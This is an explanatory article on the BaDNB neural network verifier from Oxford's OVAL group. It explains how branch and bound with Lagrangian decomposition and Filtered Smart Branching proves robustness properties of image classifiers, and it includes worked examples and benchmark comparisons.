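# Branch and bound with Lagrangian decomposition: the neural network verifier of M. Pawan Kumar's Oxford group

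## What does a complete verifier prove, and why were earlier ones slow?

Neural network verification tries to prove mathematically how a trained network behaves. A typical aim is to prove that an image classifier's answer stays the same as long as no pixel value changes by more than a small amount. The proof has to cover every such change, whereas testing can only sample them. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) introduced Branch and Dual Network Bound (BaDNB), a program that searches for these proofs. Five of the paper's seven authors, including M. Pawan Kumar, worked in Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, and the other two, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and Pushmeet Kohli, worked at DeepMind. Kumar's Oxford group is called OVAL, and its University of Oxford page, *Optimization for Vision and Learning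 (OVAL)*, lists neural network verification among the problems for which it designs optimisation algorithms.

De Palma and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to use a network in a safety-critical setting needs techniques that can prove guarantees about its behaviour. They single out adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, and note that others had broken several proposed defences against them. The group's earlier papers give self-driving cars as an example of such a setting, though the experiments in the 2021 paper use small image classifiers.

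BaDNB grew out of three earlier papers. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017; published at NeurIPS 2018) showed that several existing verifiers were all forms of branch and bound, an old search method from optimisation. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) extended that work and added BaBSR, a verifier that could handle image networks. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) presented a faster way to compute the bounds that branch and bound depends on. The 2021 BaDNB paper extends the Lagrangian decomposition paper with a new rule for splitting problems (Filtered Smart Branching), a reworked search and more experiments.

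De Palma posted the paper on 14 April 2021, noting that it was under submission to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It seems never to have appeared there. The computer science bibliography dblp lists it only as a preprint, and the only paper from that journal on ML Anthology's page for Alessandro De Palma is a different one from 2024. The 2020 conference paper and the BaBSR paper were both published.

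### Robustness as a minimisation problem

A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Take an image $a$ with the correct label $c$, a wrong label $c'$, and a perturbation radius $\epsilon$, the most by which each input value may change. The allowed inputs form a box around the image:

$$\mathcal{C} = \{x : |x_i - a_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i\}.$$

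The robustness property is then that, for every $x$ in $\mathcal{C}$, the score for $c$ is at least as high as the score for $c'$. Verifiers of this family also accept other properties that can be written as linear inequalities on the network's outputs joined by "and" and "or".

Before the search starts, the verifier puts the problem into canonical form. It adds layers to the end of the network so that the enlarged network $f_P$ has a single output, which is non-negative wherever the property holds. For one wrong label, this output is just the difference between two scores, $f_c(x) - f_{c'}(x)$. If the property concerns all nine wrong labels of a ten-class problem, the output is the smallest of nine differences, which extra maximum units can compute because a minimum is the negative of a maximum of negatives. The property is true exactly when

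$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{C}} f_P(x) \ge 0.$$

Only the sign of the minimum matters, so the verifier can often stop before it has found the minimum. A lower bound of zero or more proves the property, and a single input with a negative output disproves it. A complete verifier can prove or disprove every property, given enough time. An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound once and cannot decide the property if that bound is negative. A proof from either kind of verifier covers only one network, one image and one radius.

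### Relaxations and cheap bounds

The networks alternate between linear steps and ReLU (rectified linear unit) steps. A linear step multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights and adds constants. A ReLU step then replaces each resulting number $\hat{x}$ with $\max(\hat{x}, 0)$, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Without ReLUs, the whole network would be one linear function, which is trivial to minimize over a box. ReLUs make the problem NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance in time polynomial in its size.

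How much trouble a given ReLU causes depends on its intermediate bounds, a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ on its input $\hat{x}$ over all the allowed inputs. If $l \ge 0$, the unit always passes its input on. If $u \le 0$, it always blocks. In both cases a linear function can stand in for it. The ambiguous ReLUs, with $l < 0 < u$, are the hard ones. The triangle relaxation, which Rüdiger Ehlers introduced in 2017 in a verifier named Planet, replaces the equation $x = \max(\hat{x}, 0)$ for such a unit by three inequalities:

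$$x \ge 0, \qquad x \ge \hat{x}, \qquad x \le \frac{u(\hat{x} - l)}{u - l}.$$

Together these inequalities describe the triangle with corners $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU. Minimising the output under them is a linear program, which good commercial software can solve. The relaxed problem allows everything the real network can do and some things it can't, so its minimum is never higher than the real network's minimum and can safely be used as a lower bound.

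A verifier needs the limits $l$ and $u$ before it can draw any triangles. Each hidden unit has two such bounds, and there are thousands in total, so the method for computing them has to be fast. Interval bound propagation pushes the box of inputs through the network layer by layer and computes the worst case for each unit separately. This takes very little computation, but it does not account for units in a layer depending on the same inputs. The Wong-Kolter method encloses each ambiguous ReLU between two parallel lines, the upper edge of the triangle and a line of the same slope through the origin, and then computes each bound with one backward pass through the network. CROWN keeps the same upper line, but its lower constraint is $x \ge \hat{x}$ when $u \ge -l$ and $x \ge 0$ otherwise. It also requires one backward pass per bound. In a test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour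 photographs in ten classes, De Palma and colleagues found that interval bounds were consistently very loose and that CROWN's were much tighter on average than Wong-Kolter's.

### Branch and bound on a two-unit network

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show both how the triangle relaxation fails and how branch and bound repairs the failure. Let $x$ range over $[-1, 1]$, let both units receive $x$ as their input, and let the output be

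$$y = 0.25 + a - b, \qquad a = \max(x, 0), \quad b = \max(x, 0).$$

The two ReLU terms cancel, so $y$ is always 0.25 and the property $y \ge 0$ is true. But a verifier treats $a$ and $b$ as separate units. Both have the limits $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so the relaxation requires $a \ge 0$, $a \ge x$ and $a \le (x+1)/2$, and the same for $b$. For any given $x$, $y$ is smallest when $a$ has its lowest permitted value and $b$ its highest. At $x = 0$ these values are 0 and 0.5, which gives the minimum, $y = -0.25$. Because this lower bound is negative, it neither proves nor disproves the property.

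The faster methods do no better than the triangle here. Interval bounds give $-0.75$ because they allow $a$ to be 0 while $b$ is 1. CROWN also gives $-0.75$, while Wong-Kolter happens to match the triangle's $-0.25$. On CIFAR-10, CROWN is better than Wong-Kolter on average, so this reversal is a reason to compute both and keep the better bound.

Branch and bound first looks for a counterexample. The network's output at any input is an upper bound on the minimum, and a natural input to try is the point that minimizes the relaxation, $x = 0$. The network outputs 0.25 there, so this input is not a counterexample. (If the constant were $-0.1$ instead of 0.25, the output would be $-0.1$, which would disprove the property.) The minimum lies between $-0.25$ and 0.25, so its sign is still unknown, and the verifier splits the problem in two at the point where the first ReLU bends.

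In one subproblem $x \ge 0$, so the first unit passes its input on and $a = x$. The restriction also tightens the limits on the second unit's input from $[-1, 1]$ to $[0, 1]$. That unit is therefore no longer ambiguous, so $b = x$, and the lower bound on $y$ is 0.25. In the other subproblem $x \le 0$, so both units output 0, and the bound is again 0.25. Neither subproblem can contain a counterexample, so the verifier discards both and the proof is complete.

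The verifier can stop after one split in this example only because it updates the second unit's limits. If it had kept the old limits of $-1$ and 1, each half would still have contained the point $x = 0$ with $b = 0.5$, and both lower bounds would have stayed at $-0.25$. It would then have had to split the second unit too and finish with four cases. BaBSR would have to do this, because after a split it recomputes limits only for later layers, and these two units share a layer. Recomputing more limits means fewer subproblems but more work on each, and the right balance has to be found by experiment.

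On a real network the procedure is the same but takes more rounds. The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems, takes one, splits it, bounds the two parts, and discards any part whose lower bound is above zero. It stops when the list is empty (the property is true) or when it finds an input that gives a negative output (the property is false). The search must end, because the relaxation is exact once every ReLU has a fixed state. But $N$ ambiguous ReLUs allow up to $2^N$ combinations of states, so the search is practical only if the verifier discards subproblems early.

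### BaBSR and its linear programs

In the 2017 paper, Bunel and colleagues broke this procedure into three parts: a strategy for choosing the next subproblem, a rule for splitting it, and a method for bounding it. Reluplex, a verifier by Guy Katz and co-authors, and Ehlers's Planet both fitted this scheme, and describing them this way exposed weak parts that could be replaced. The gains were large on small networks. On a benchmark of 188 properties of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, Reluplex settled 79.26% within two hours, while a new combination of parts that split the range of one input at a time settled 98.40% within one hour.

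Those networks have five inputs, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and the computation needed to choose which input to split grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs. BaBSR therefore splits on ReLUs, as in the toy example. In each round it takes the subproblem with the lowest lower bound and scores every ambiguous ReLU by roughly estimating how much splitting it would raise the bound. It computes all the scores in one backward pass. BaBSR splits the ReLU with the highest score, updates the intermediate bounds with the tighter of the bounds from interval propagation and Wong-Kolter, and solves the triangle relaxation of each new subproblem with Gurobi, a commercial linear programming solver. Finally, it runs the network on the input that Gurobi returns to check whether it is a counterexample.

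Solving the linear programs is the slow step. Bunel and colleagues timed it on two networks that classify handwritten digits. One program took 0.17 seconds on the network with 1,226 ReLUs. On the network with 4,804 ReLUs, it took more than 2 seconds according to one passage of the paper and more than 5 according to another. At 5 seconds each, one processor core can solve about 720 programs in an hour, while a search may need many thousands of subproblems. BaBSR still beat the two strongest rivals overall in that test, but its designers named the linear programs as the main obstacle to verifying larger networks and called for a solver that exploits the structure of neural networks.

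According to the first Lagrangian decomposition paper, by Bunel and colleagues, a general-purpose solver often has to treat a convolution, a layer that applies the same few weights at every position of the image, as an arbitrary large matrix. It also runs on ordinary processors, so it can't solve hundreds of problems at once as a graphics processor (GPU) can. Stopping it early doesn't help much. When De Palma and colleagues put a time limit on Gurobi in 2021, the bounds became significantly worse and the running time hardly fell, because each iteration takes so long.

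### The OVAL test set

To measure progress on complete verification, De Palma and colleagues needed properties that were hard but solvable. They took them from a collection of CIFAR-10 problems that Lu and Kumar had built for *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) to train and test a neural network that chooses splits. In their 2021 paper, De Palma and colleagues use 100 properties on each of three convolutional networks and call the selection OVAL. The Base network has two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. Wide has the same layers with twice as many channels in the convolutions, and Deep has four convolutional layers. Lu and Kumar trained all three for robustness with a method by Wong and Kolter, and kept them small because of the linear programs.

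Each property pairs an image that the network classifies correctly with one wrong label, picked at random. The verifier must determine whether any change to the image within a given radius could make that label score higher than the correct one. Lu and Kumar chose the radius by binary search, running BaBSR at each step, and kept only radii at which BaBSR either proved the property or ran out of time. At a small radius most ReLUs have a fixed state, so the proof is easy, and at a large radius counterexamples are easy to find. The hard cases lie in between, where many ReLUs don't have a fixed state.

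Choosing properties this way leaves out those that every verifier solves at once and those that none can solve, which is why De Palma and colleagues consider the set an effective testing ground. But the difficulty is specific to BaBSR, so a speed-up over BaBSR on these properties may not carry over to properties chosen another way. The set also contains no property that BaBSR had disproved, so it mostly measures how fast a verifier finds proofs. Each property concerns a single wrong label, so a proof doesn't show that the image is safe from being misclassified as one of the other eight.

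De Palma and colleagues allowed one hour per property and counted every timeout as a full hour. Their baseline was BaBSR with Gurobi, and they sped it up by bounding different subproblems in parallel on six processor cores. The last column of the table is the average time divided by the average number of subproblems.

| Network | Activations | Radii | Average time | Average subproblems | Timeouts | Time per subproblem |
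|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3,172 | 0.061–0.253 | 1,352 s | 7,014 | 25% | 0.19 s |
| Wide | 6,244 | 0.061–0.216 | 1,237 s | 2,737 | 17% | 0.45 s |
| Deep | 6,756 | 0.061–0.259 | 783 s | 848 | 7% | 0.92 s |

Deep has about twice as many activations as Base, but each of its subproblems took nearly five times as long, even with six cores.

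## How does Lagrangian decomposition bound a network's output?

Gurobi is slow on BaBSR's linear programs partly because it handles the whole network as one problem. But most of the constraints only link the numbers in one layer to those in the next. Lagrangian decomposition, which Monique Guignard and Siwhan Kim published in 1987, uses this kind of structure to split a problem into pieces. It gives each piece its own copy of the variables it shares with its neighbours, then multiplies the differences between copies by weights and adds them to the objective. Bunel and colleagues applied it to the triangle relaxation in a paper for the 2020 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, and BaDNB computes its bounds the same way.

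### Copies and prices

Let $x_0$ be the network's input, $\hat{x}_k$ the vector of inputs to the ReLUs of layer $k$ (the pre-activations), and $x_k$ the vector of their outputs. Each linear layer computes $\hat{x}_{k+1} = W_{k+1}x_k + b_{k+1}$, and the last one produces $\hat{x}_n$, the single output to minimise. The first piece of the problem contains the input box and the first linear layer. Every later piece contains one layer of ReLUs, each relaxed to its triangle, and the linear layer after it.

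Neighbouring pieces share only the pre-activations $\hat{x}_k$, which come out of one piece and go into the next. The decomposition therefore makes two copies of them, $\hat{x}_{A,k}$ for the piece that produces them and $\hat{x}_{B,k}$ for the piece that receives them. As long as the copies have to be equal, this changes nothing. The next step is to drop that requirement and charge for disagreement instead, with one price for each hidden unit, positive or negative, collected in the vectors $\rho_k$:

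$$q(\rho) = \min \Big[\, \hat{x}_{A,n} + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \rho_k^T \left(\hat{x}_{B,k} - \hat{x}_{A,k}\right) \Big].$$

The minimum runs over all values that satisfy the constraints inside each piece.

For any choice of multipliers $\rho$, $q(\rho)$ is a valid lower bound. At the point where the relaxation reaches its minimum, the copies agree, so the multiplier terms vanish and the expression in brackets equals that minimum. Since $q(\rho)$ is the smallest value of the expression over a set that includes this point, it can't be any higher. Badly chosen multipliers loosen the bound but don't invalidate it, so a solver can stop after any number of steps and still use the bound in a proof. Bunel and colleagues point out that most linear programming methods give a valid bound only once they have solved the problem to optimality. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*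 (2026) also relies on a dual bound that holds for every permitted choice of its multipliers.

### A minimum in closed form

Once the copies no longer have to agree, the minimization splits into many small problems with closed-form solutions. In the first problem, the only term that depends on the input is $-\rho_1^T W_1 x_0$, which is linear in the pixel values. Minimizing it puts each pixel at the top or bottom of its range, depending on the sign of its coefficient, so the solution is a corner of the input box.

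In the later pieces each ReLU has a problem of its own. Let $r$ be the price on the unit's input and $c$ the unit's entry in $\rho_{k+1}^T W_{k+1}$, which carries the next layer's prices back through the weights (for the output, $\rho_n = -1$). The unit contributes the minimum of $r\hat{x} - cx$ over its triangle. A linear function on a triangle is smallest at one of the corners, here $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, so the solver only has to compare three numbers:

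$$\min\{\, r\,l,\;\; 0,\;\; (r - c)\,u \,\}.$$

For a ReLU with a fixed state, the triangle shrinks to a line segment and the solver compares the two ends.

Computing $c$ for a whole layer is the same operation as sending gradients backwards during training, and computing $\hat{x}_{A,k+1}$ is an ordinary forward step. The solver can therefore use existing fast convolution routines for training networks.

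The two-unit network from the previous section, with $y = 0.25 + a - b$ and both ReLUs receiving the same $x$ from $[-1, 1]$, has two prices, $r_1$ and $r_2$. The input piece contributes the minimum of $-(r_1 + r_2)x$, which is $-|r_1 + r_2|$. Adding the constant and the three corner values for each ReLU gives

$$q(r_1, r_2) = 0.25 - |r_1 + r_2| + \min(-r_1,\, 0,\, r_1 + 1) + \min(-r_2,\, 0,\, r_2 - 1).$$

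When both multipliers are zero, disagreement carries no penalty. The first ReLU outputs 0, the second outputs 1, and $q = -0.75$. This is the interval bound, which zero multipliers also give on larger networks. With multipliers $(-0.5, 0.5)$, the last three terms are 0, 0 and $-0.5$, so $q = -0.25$. That is also the minimum of the triangle relaxation, so no other multipliers can improve on it.

### Two solvers for the prices

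The function $q$ is concave, so a search can't get stuck on a lower peak. But it has kinks, where it has no gradient. Supergradient ascent copes with these by using the disagreement itself as the direction of each step:

$$\rho_k \leftarrow \rho_k + \alpha\,(\hat{x}_{B,k} - \hat{x}_{A,k}).$$

The solver finds the values that minimize the Lagrangian at the current multipliers, subtracts one copy of the duplicated variables from the other, and uses the difference to update the multipliers with step size $\alpha$. In practice, Bunel and colleagues use Adam, a refinement of gradient steps that is standard in neural network training.

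At a kink, several solutions tie, and some of them give a step in the wrong direction. In the example, with multipliers $(0, 0)$, one solution has $x = 0$ in the input piece, while the two ReLUs have inputs of $-1$ and $1$. The disagreement is $(-1, 1)$, and a step of size 0.5 reaches the best multipliers. In another solution, $x = 1$ and the ReLUs have inputs of 0 and 1. The disagreement is $(-1, 0)$, and the same step size lowers the bound to $-1.25$. Since a step can make the bound worse, the user has to tune the schedule of step sizes.

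The proximal method instead maximises $q$ minus a penalty for moving the prices far from their current values. The best price change has a formula, and substituting it gives the augmented Lagrangian, which is the expression inside the minimum above plus a squared term,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \frac{1}{2\eta_k} \left\| \hat{x}_{B,k} - \hat{x}_{A,k} \right\|^2.$$

After minimising this sum, the solver changes the Lagrange multipliers by $(\hat{x}_{B,k} - \hat{x}_{A,k})/\eta_k$. In the example, with $\eta = 1$ and multipliers of zero, the minimum is at $x = 0.5$ in the input piece and at ReLU inputs of 0 and 1. The difference is $(-0.5, 0.5)$, so a single update reaches the best multipliers.

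The squared term couples neighbouring pieces again, so this inner minimum has no closed form. The solver approximates it with the 1956 Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which minimises a linear approximation of the objective at the current point. This is the same corner-picking problem as before, with slightly different multipliers. The algorithm then moves part of the way from the current point towards the linear problem's solution. It updates one layer at a time, so each layer's step uses the newest values from its neighbours. Along the line between the two points, the objective is quadratic in the step size, so a formula gives the best step, limited to between 0 and 1.

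This removes the need for a step schedule in the inner problem, but the user still has to choose $\eta$. A large $\eta$ makes the inner problem easier and the changes to the Lagrange multipliers smaller. In the experiments, the solver made only two passes over the layers for each multiplier update. The final bound is still valid when the solver stops this early, because it is computed by evaluating $q$ exactly at the last multipliers.

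### Why the same prices give a tighter bound

DeepMind researchers had already built an iterative solver of this kind, described in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018). They started from the original problem rather than the relaxed one and attached multipliers to every equation in it, $\mu$ for the linear layers and $\lambda$ for the activation functions. Their bound also holds for any multipliers, and their method works with any activation function. For ReLU networks, they proved that the best bound it can reach is that of the triangle relaxation. Dvijotham and his coauthor Pushmeet Kohli later worked on the decomposition papers as well.

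Both methods therefore arrive at the same bound if they run long enough. A verifier stops them early, however, so the quality of the bound along the way matters. Theorem 2 in the paper by De Palma and colleagues concerns exactly this. If $d(\mu, \lambda)$ is the older bound for a ReLU network, then

$$q(\mu) \ge d(\mu, \lambda) \quad \text{for every } \mu \text{ and } \lambda.$$

The two sides are equal when $\lambda_{n-1} = -W_n^T \mathbf{1}$ and $\lambda_{k-1} = W_k^T \mu_k$ for the earlier layers. So $q(\mu)$ is the best bound the older method could get from $\mu$ with any $\lambda$. The decomposition uses this $\lambda$ automatically and searches over half as many variables.

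The proof compares how the two methods treat a ReLU. The older dual minimises over the unit's input and output separately, while the decomposition minimises over both together, within the triangle. The sum of two separate minima never exceeds the minimum of the sum. In the example, the decomposition gives a bound of $-0.25$ with multipliers $(-0.5, 0.5)$. With the same values for $\mu$, the older dual also gives $-0.25$ if $\lambda = (-1, 1)$, but only $-1.75$ if $\lambda = (0, 0)$.

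De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that Hadi Salman and co-authors wrote down the restricted form of the older dual in a 2019 appendix. Salman's group did not examine how this form could benefit an iterative solver.

### Starting from CROWN

The search for good Lagrange multipliers $\rho$ can start from the backward pass of CROWN or of the Wong-Kolter method instead of from zero. Either pass yields a number for every hidden unit. By Proposition 3 of the same paper, using these numbers as $\rho$ makes $q(\rho)$ equal to that method's bound. In the example, CROWN's pass gives $\rho = (-1, 0.5)$ and a bound of $-0.75$. The Wong-Kolter pass gives $\rho = (-0.5, 0.5)$, which happens to be optimal here.

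Each fast method thus corresponds to one fixed choice of Lagrange multipliers, which the solver can then improve. The 2020 version started from the Wong-Kolter multipliers and the 2021 version from CROWN's. In branch and bound, the first problem starts from CROWN's multipliers, and each subproblem starts from the final multipliers of its parent problem.

### How tight are the bounds?

De Palma and colleagues compared the bounds, without any splitting, on CIFAR-10 test images and a network with the same layers as Wide. They trained the network on adversarial examples with changes of up to 8/255 per input value and tested it at a radius of 12/255. For each image, they bounded the difference between the correct label's score and each of the other nine scores. They measured the running time and each bound's distance from the triangle relaxation's optimum, which they computed with Gurobi. The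 test measures how tight the bounds are, but not how many images a method can prove robust.

They compared the dual solvers at three time budgets, choosing the numbers of iterations so that each solver took the same average time. Supergradient ascent gave consistently better bounds on the decomposition than on the older dual. Both runs used Adam with the same settings, which were the best for each, so the difference comes from the choice of dual. Evaluating $q$ at the multipliers $\mu$ found by the older method also improved that method's bounds, as expected from Theorem 2, but optimising $q$ directly was better still. The proximal solver had the best average bounds of the three solvers, although its results varied more between images.

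The decomposition had a larger advantage on a second network, which was trained without regard to robustness and tested at 5/255. On some of that network's properties, the older method's bounds were still rather loose after 1,040 iterations. However, the dual solvers' tighter bounds took much longer to compute, about a thousand times as long as CROWN's on the first network.

### Replacing Gurobi inside BaBSR

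That extra computation is worthwhile only if it saves enough subproblems. De Palma and colleagues tested this on the OVAL test set by changing only the method BaBSR uses to bound each subproblem. They gave the proximal solver 100 iterations per bound, supergradient ascent 160 and the older dual 260, which took roughly equal time. The table shows the average time per property, with the share of timeouts in parentheses.

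| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, six processor cores | 1,352 s (25%) | 1,237 s (17%) | 783 s (7%) |
| Older dual, GPU | 813 s (20%) | 639 s (13%) | 257 s (4%) |
| Decomposition, supergradient, GPU | 776 s (19%) | 562 s (12%) | 229 s (3%) |
| Decomposition, proximal, GPU | 809 s (20%) | 499 s (10%) | 207 s (3%) |
| Better of CROWN and Wong-Kolter, GPU | 2,418 s (66%) | 3,043 s (84%) | 2,055 s (53%) |

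On Base, the verifier processed an average of about 166,000 subproblems with the proximal solver and 7,000 with Gurobi, yet it took 40% less time with the proximal solver. The proximal bounds are looser, so the verifier closes fewer subproblems immediately and the search tree grows. But each subproblem took about 5 milliseconds instead of 190, mainly because the GPU works on hundreds of them together.

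These averages exaggerate how many extra subproblems the looser bounds require. They include the searches that timed out, and in an hour a fast method visits far more subproblems than a slow one. On Base, the 20 timeouts account for 720 of the proximal solver's average of 809 seconds, and presumably for most of its subproblems. The 2020 experiments give a cleaner comparison because Bunel and colleagues counted subproblems only for properties that the verifier settled. They sorted the Base properties by how long Gurobi took. On the easy ones, Gurobi averaged 580 subproblems and the proximal solver 1,378. On the medium ones, the averages were 1,409 and 3,270. The looser bounds required a little more than twice as many subproblems, but the average time fell from 546 to 74 seconds on the easy properties and from 1,370 to 130 on the medium ones.

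With only the fastest bounds, CROWN and Wong-Kolter, the verifier timed out on more than half the properties of every network. These bounds closed far fewer subproblems and cut the time per subproblem by only about a third. A subproblem on Base still took about 3 milliseconds because BaBSR does other work at each split, such as updating the intermediate bounds. CROWN and Wong-Kolter also can't reuse results from earlier subproblems, whereas a dual solver starts each subproblem from multipliers that are already good.

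The table also shows how much of the gain comes from the decomposition and how much from using any fast dual solver. Replacing Gurobi with the older dual brings nearly all of the proximal solver's gain on Base, about 80% of it on Wide and about 90% on Deep. Compared with the older dual, the proximal solver cut the average time by less than 1% on Base and by about 20% on the two larger networks.

Some of the gain over Gurobi also comes from the hardware. In 2020, when Gurobi ran on a single core, the proximal solver was 4.3 times as fast on Base, 3.3 times on Wide and 7.8 times on Deep. In 2021, with six cores for Gurobi and fewer properties, the ratios were 1.7, 2.5 and 3.8. Bunel and colleagues consider it fair to use a GPU in the comparison, since running in parallel is one of the method's main advantages over a general-purpose solver.

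## How does the verifier choose its splits and use the GPU?

The dual solver greatly reduced the computation needed for each subproblem, but its looser bounds leave more subproblems to solve, and a fifth of the properties on Base still timed out. BaDNB therefore also changes which ReLU the verifier splits, how often it updates the intermediate bounds and how long it spends on each lower bound.

### Strong branching and BaBSR's shortcut

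A good split raises the lower bounds of both subproblems it creates (its children), ideally above zero, so that the verifier can discard them. Full strong branching, a rule from integer programming, computes bounds for both children of every possible split and picks the best split. Lu and Kumar consider it one of the best rules for keeping the number of branches low, but far too slow for neural networks. Base has 3,172 ReLUs, so choosing one split could require up to 6,344 bounds. At the proximal solver's 5 milliseconds per subproblem, that would take about half a minute, and a search may need thousands of splits.

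Even with a faster bounding method, testing every possible split is too slow when a network has thousands of ReLUs. For splits on the inputs, Bunel and colleagues had tested both halves of every input's range with Wong-Kolter bounds, which takes two backward passes per candidate. BaBSR instead estimates the effects of all splits from a single backward pass.

The pass gives each ReLU a number $\lambda$, the rate at which the network's final output falls as the ReLU's output rises. Let $l$ and $u$ be the unit's intermediate bounds and $d$ its bias, the constant that the linear layer adds to its input. The upper edge of the triangle lies above the true ReLU by at most $-ul/(u-l)$, and this slack can lower the bound by

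$$t = \frac{-ul}{u-l}\max(\lambda, 0).$$

Splitting the unit removes the slack and also changes how the bias enters the bound. The estimated gains in the blocking child (input at most zero) and the passing child (input at least zero) are

$$g_{\text{block}} = t + \frac{u\lambda d}{u-l}, \qquad g_{\text{pass}} = t + \frac{l\lambda d}{u-l}.$$

BaBSR's score is the absolute value of the smaller gain. The verifier splits the ReLU with the highest score. If that score is below a threshold, it instead splits the ReLU with the highest $t$. The estimate is rough because it leaves out how a split changes the terms for earlier layers and the intermediate bounds of other units.

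### Filtered Smart Branching

Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) uses a score of this kind only to draw up a shortlist, then tests the shortlist with proper bounds. It also changes the score. De Palma and colleagues write BaBSR's score in an equivalent form,

$$\left|\max(0, \lambda d) - \frac{u\lambda d}{u-l} - t\right|,$$

in which 0 stands for the blocking child and $\lambda d$ for the passing child. FSB replaces the maximum with a minimum. The stated aim is to favour splits that improve both children instead of just one, which keeps the search tree balanced.

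The printed formulas do not match that aim. The expression between the bars is the gain with its sign reversed, so the maximum selects the smaller of the two gains and the minimum selects the larger. Either the formula or the explanation must contain a mistake. The experimental results are valid either way, because they measure what the program did.

From each layer, FSB shortlists the ReLU with the highest new score and the ReLU with the highest $t$, which may be the same unit. Base has three layers of ReLUs, so the shortlist has at most six candidates with twelve children. Deep has five layers, which gives at most ten candidates. FSB bounds each child with both CROWN and Wong-Kolter and keeps the better bound. If $D$ is the shortlist and $L(d, h)$ is the bound for child $h$ of split $d$, it chooses

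$$\arg\max_{d \in D}\; \min_{h \in \{1,2\}} L(d, h).$$

FSB thus scores each split by the lower of its two children's bounds. Suppose one split gives bounds of 0.3 and $-0.5$, and another gives $-0.1$ and $-0.1$. FSB takes the second split, although the first would close one child immediately. It does so because the verifier has to close both children in the end, and a child at $-0.5$ probably has a large tree below it.

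Computing twelve or twenty fast bounds adds little to the running time. In the group's implementation, choosing the splits took negligible time compared with bounding the subproblems.

### Comparison with a learned rule

Kumar's group already had another approximation of strong branching, a graph neural network that Lu and Kumar had trained to imitate its choices. The input graph is the network under verification, with one node per unit and the weights on the edges. Each node starts with data such as the unit's bias, intermediate bounds and values in the current relaxation. The graph network passes information forwards and backwards through the layers, then scores every ambiguous ReLU. If the chosen split turns out badly, the verifier falls back on BaBSR's score. Lu and Kumar found that this method roughly halved both the number of branches and the running time compared with the best hand-designed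 rule. A graph network trained on small networks and easy properties also worked on larger networks and harder properties.

De Palma and colleagues compared the rules on the OVAL test set, using the proximal solver to compute all bounds. They retrained the graph network for this solver. The table gives the average time per property, with the average number of subproblems in parentheses.

| Splitting rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
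|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR's score | 823 s (146,700) | 524 s (67,496) | 234 s (15,443) |
| Score with the minimum | 704 s (125,989) | 300 s (38,477) | 256 s (13,573) |
| Graph neural network | 634 s (92,904) | 275 s (25,337) | 88 s (3,959) |
| FSB | 546 s (85,434) | 247 s (20,324) | 32 s (1,702) |

The times for BaBSR's score differ slightly from those in the previous section because here the verifier also computed an upper limit on the output of each relaxed subproblem, and discarded the subproblem if this limit fell below the lower bound. That can happen when a split contradicts earlier ones, so that no input satisfies all of them.

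FSB was the fastest rule on every network. It was faster than BaBSR's score by a third on Base, by half on Wide and by a factor of seven on Deep. The new score alone accounts for most of the gain on Wide, but it made the search slower on Deep. There the verifier visited 12% fewer subproblems than with BaBSR's score, but each took 24% longer because the verifier tended to split ReLUs in earlier layers and had to recompute the intermediate bounds of all later layers after each split. With FSB, each subproblem on Deep took just as long, about 19 milliseconds, but the verifier visited only a ninth as many as with BaBSR's score.

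The result against the graph network is more surprising, because the test properties come from the collection that Lu and Kumar built to train and test that network. FSB needs no training, yet it took 14% less time than the graph network on Base, 10% less on Wide and 63% less on Deep. The average for Wide understates the difference, because 6% of its properties timed out under both rules and add 216 seconds to each average. The properties the verifier settled took about 33 seconds on average with FSB and 62 with the graph network.

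Work on learned rules has continued. Jaeckle, Lu and Kumar (2021), in *Neural Network Branch-and-Bound for Neural Network Verification*, added a second graph network that computes bounds, and *Learning to Split* (2025) describes a rule guided by reinforcement learning. But hand-designed rules are still widely used. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, call FSB the standard heuristic in recent work. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), a variant of FSB is the default in α,β-CROWN, a verifier from other research groups.

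FSB tests each candidate by looking one split ahead. Davis and colleagues tried looking two splits ahead in α,β-CROWN, with 15 candidates per decision. They did this only for the first five rounds of the search, when a bad choice does the most harm. On properties that needed branch and bound, the verifier became 15 to 24% faster on average, depending on the network, but it settled only two more properties across six networks.

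### Intermediate bounds computed once

After every split, BaBSR updates the intermediate bounds of all layers after the split ReLU. A split in the first layer of the Deep network affects 4,708 later units, each with a lower and an upper bound, so one child subproblem can require 9,416 bounds before the verifier starts on the output. This work was a negligible part of the running time when Gurobi took most of a second per subproblem, but it becomes a large part with a fast dual solver.

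BaDNB replaces interval bounds with CROWN bounds, so each layer uses the tighter of the CROWN and Wong-Kolter bounds. It also computes these bounds only once, at the root of the search tree, and reuses them for every later subproblem, changing only the bounds of the split ReLUs.

This choice can double the work in the earlier example, where $y = 0.25 + a - b$ and both ReLUs receive the same $x$ from $[-1, 1]$. If the verifier first splits the unit that outputs $a$, it ends with four subproblems instead of two, and two of the four contain only the point $x = 0$.

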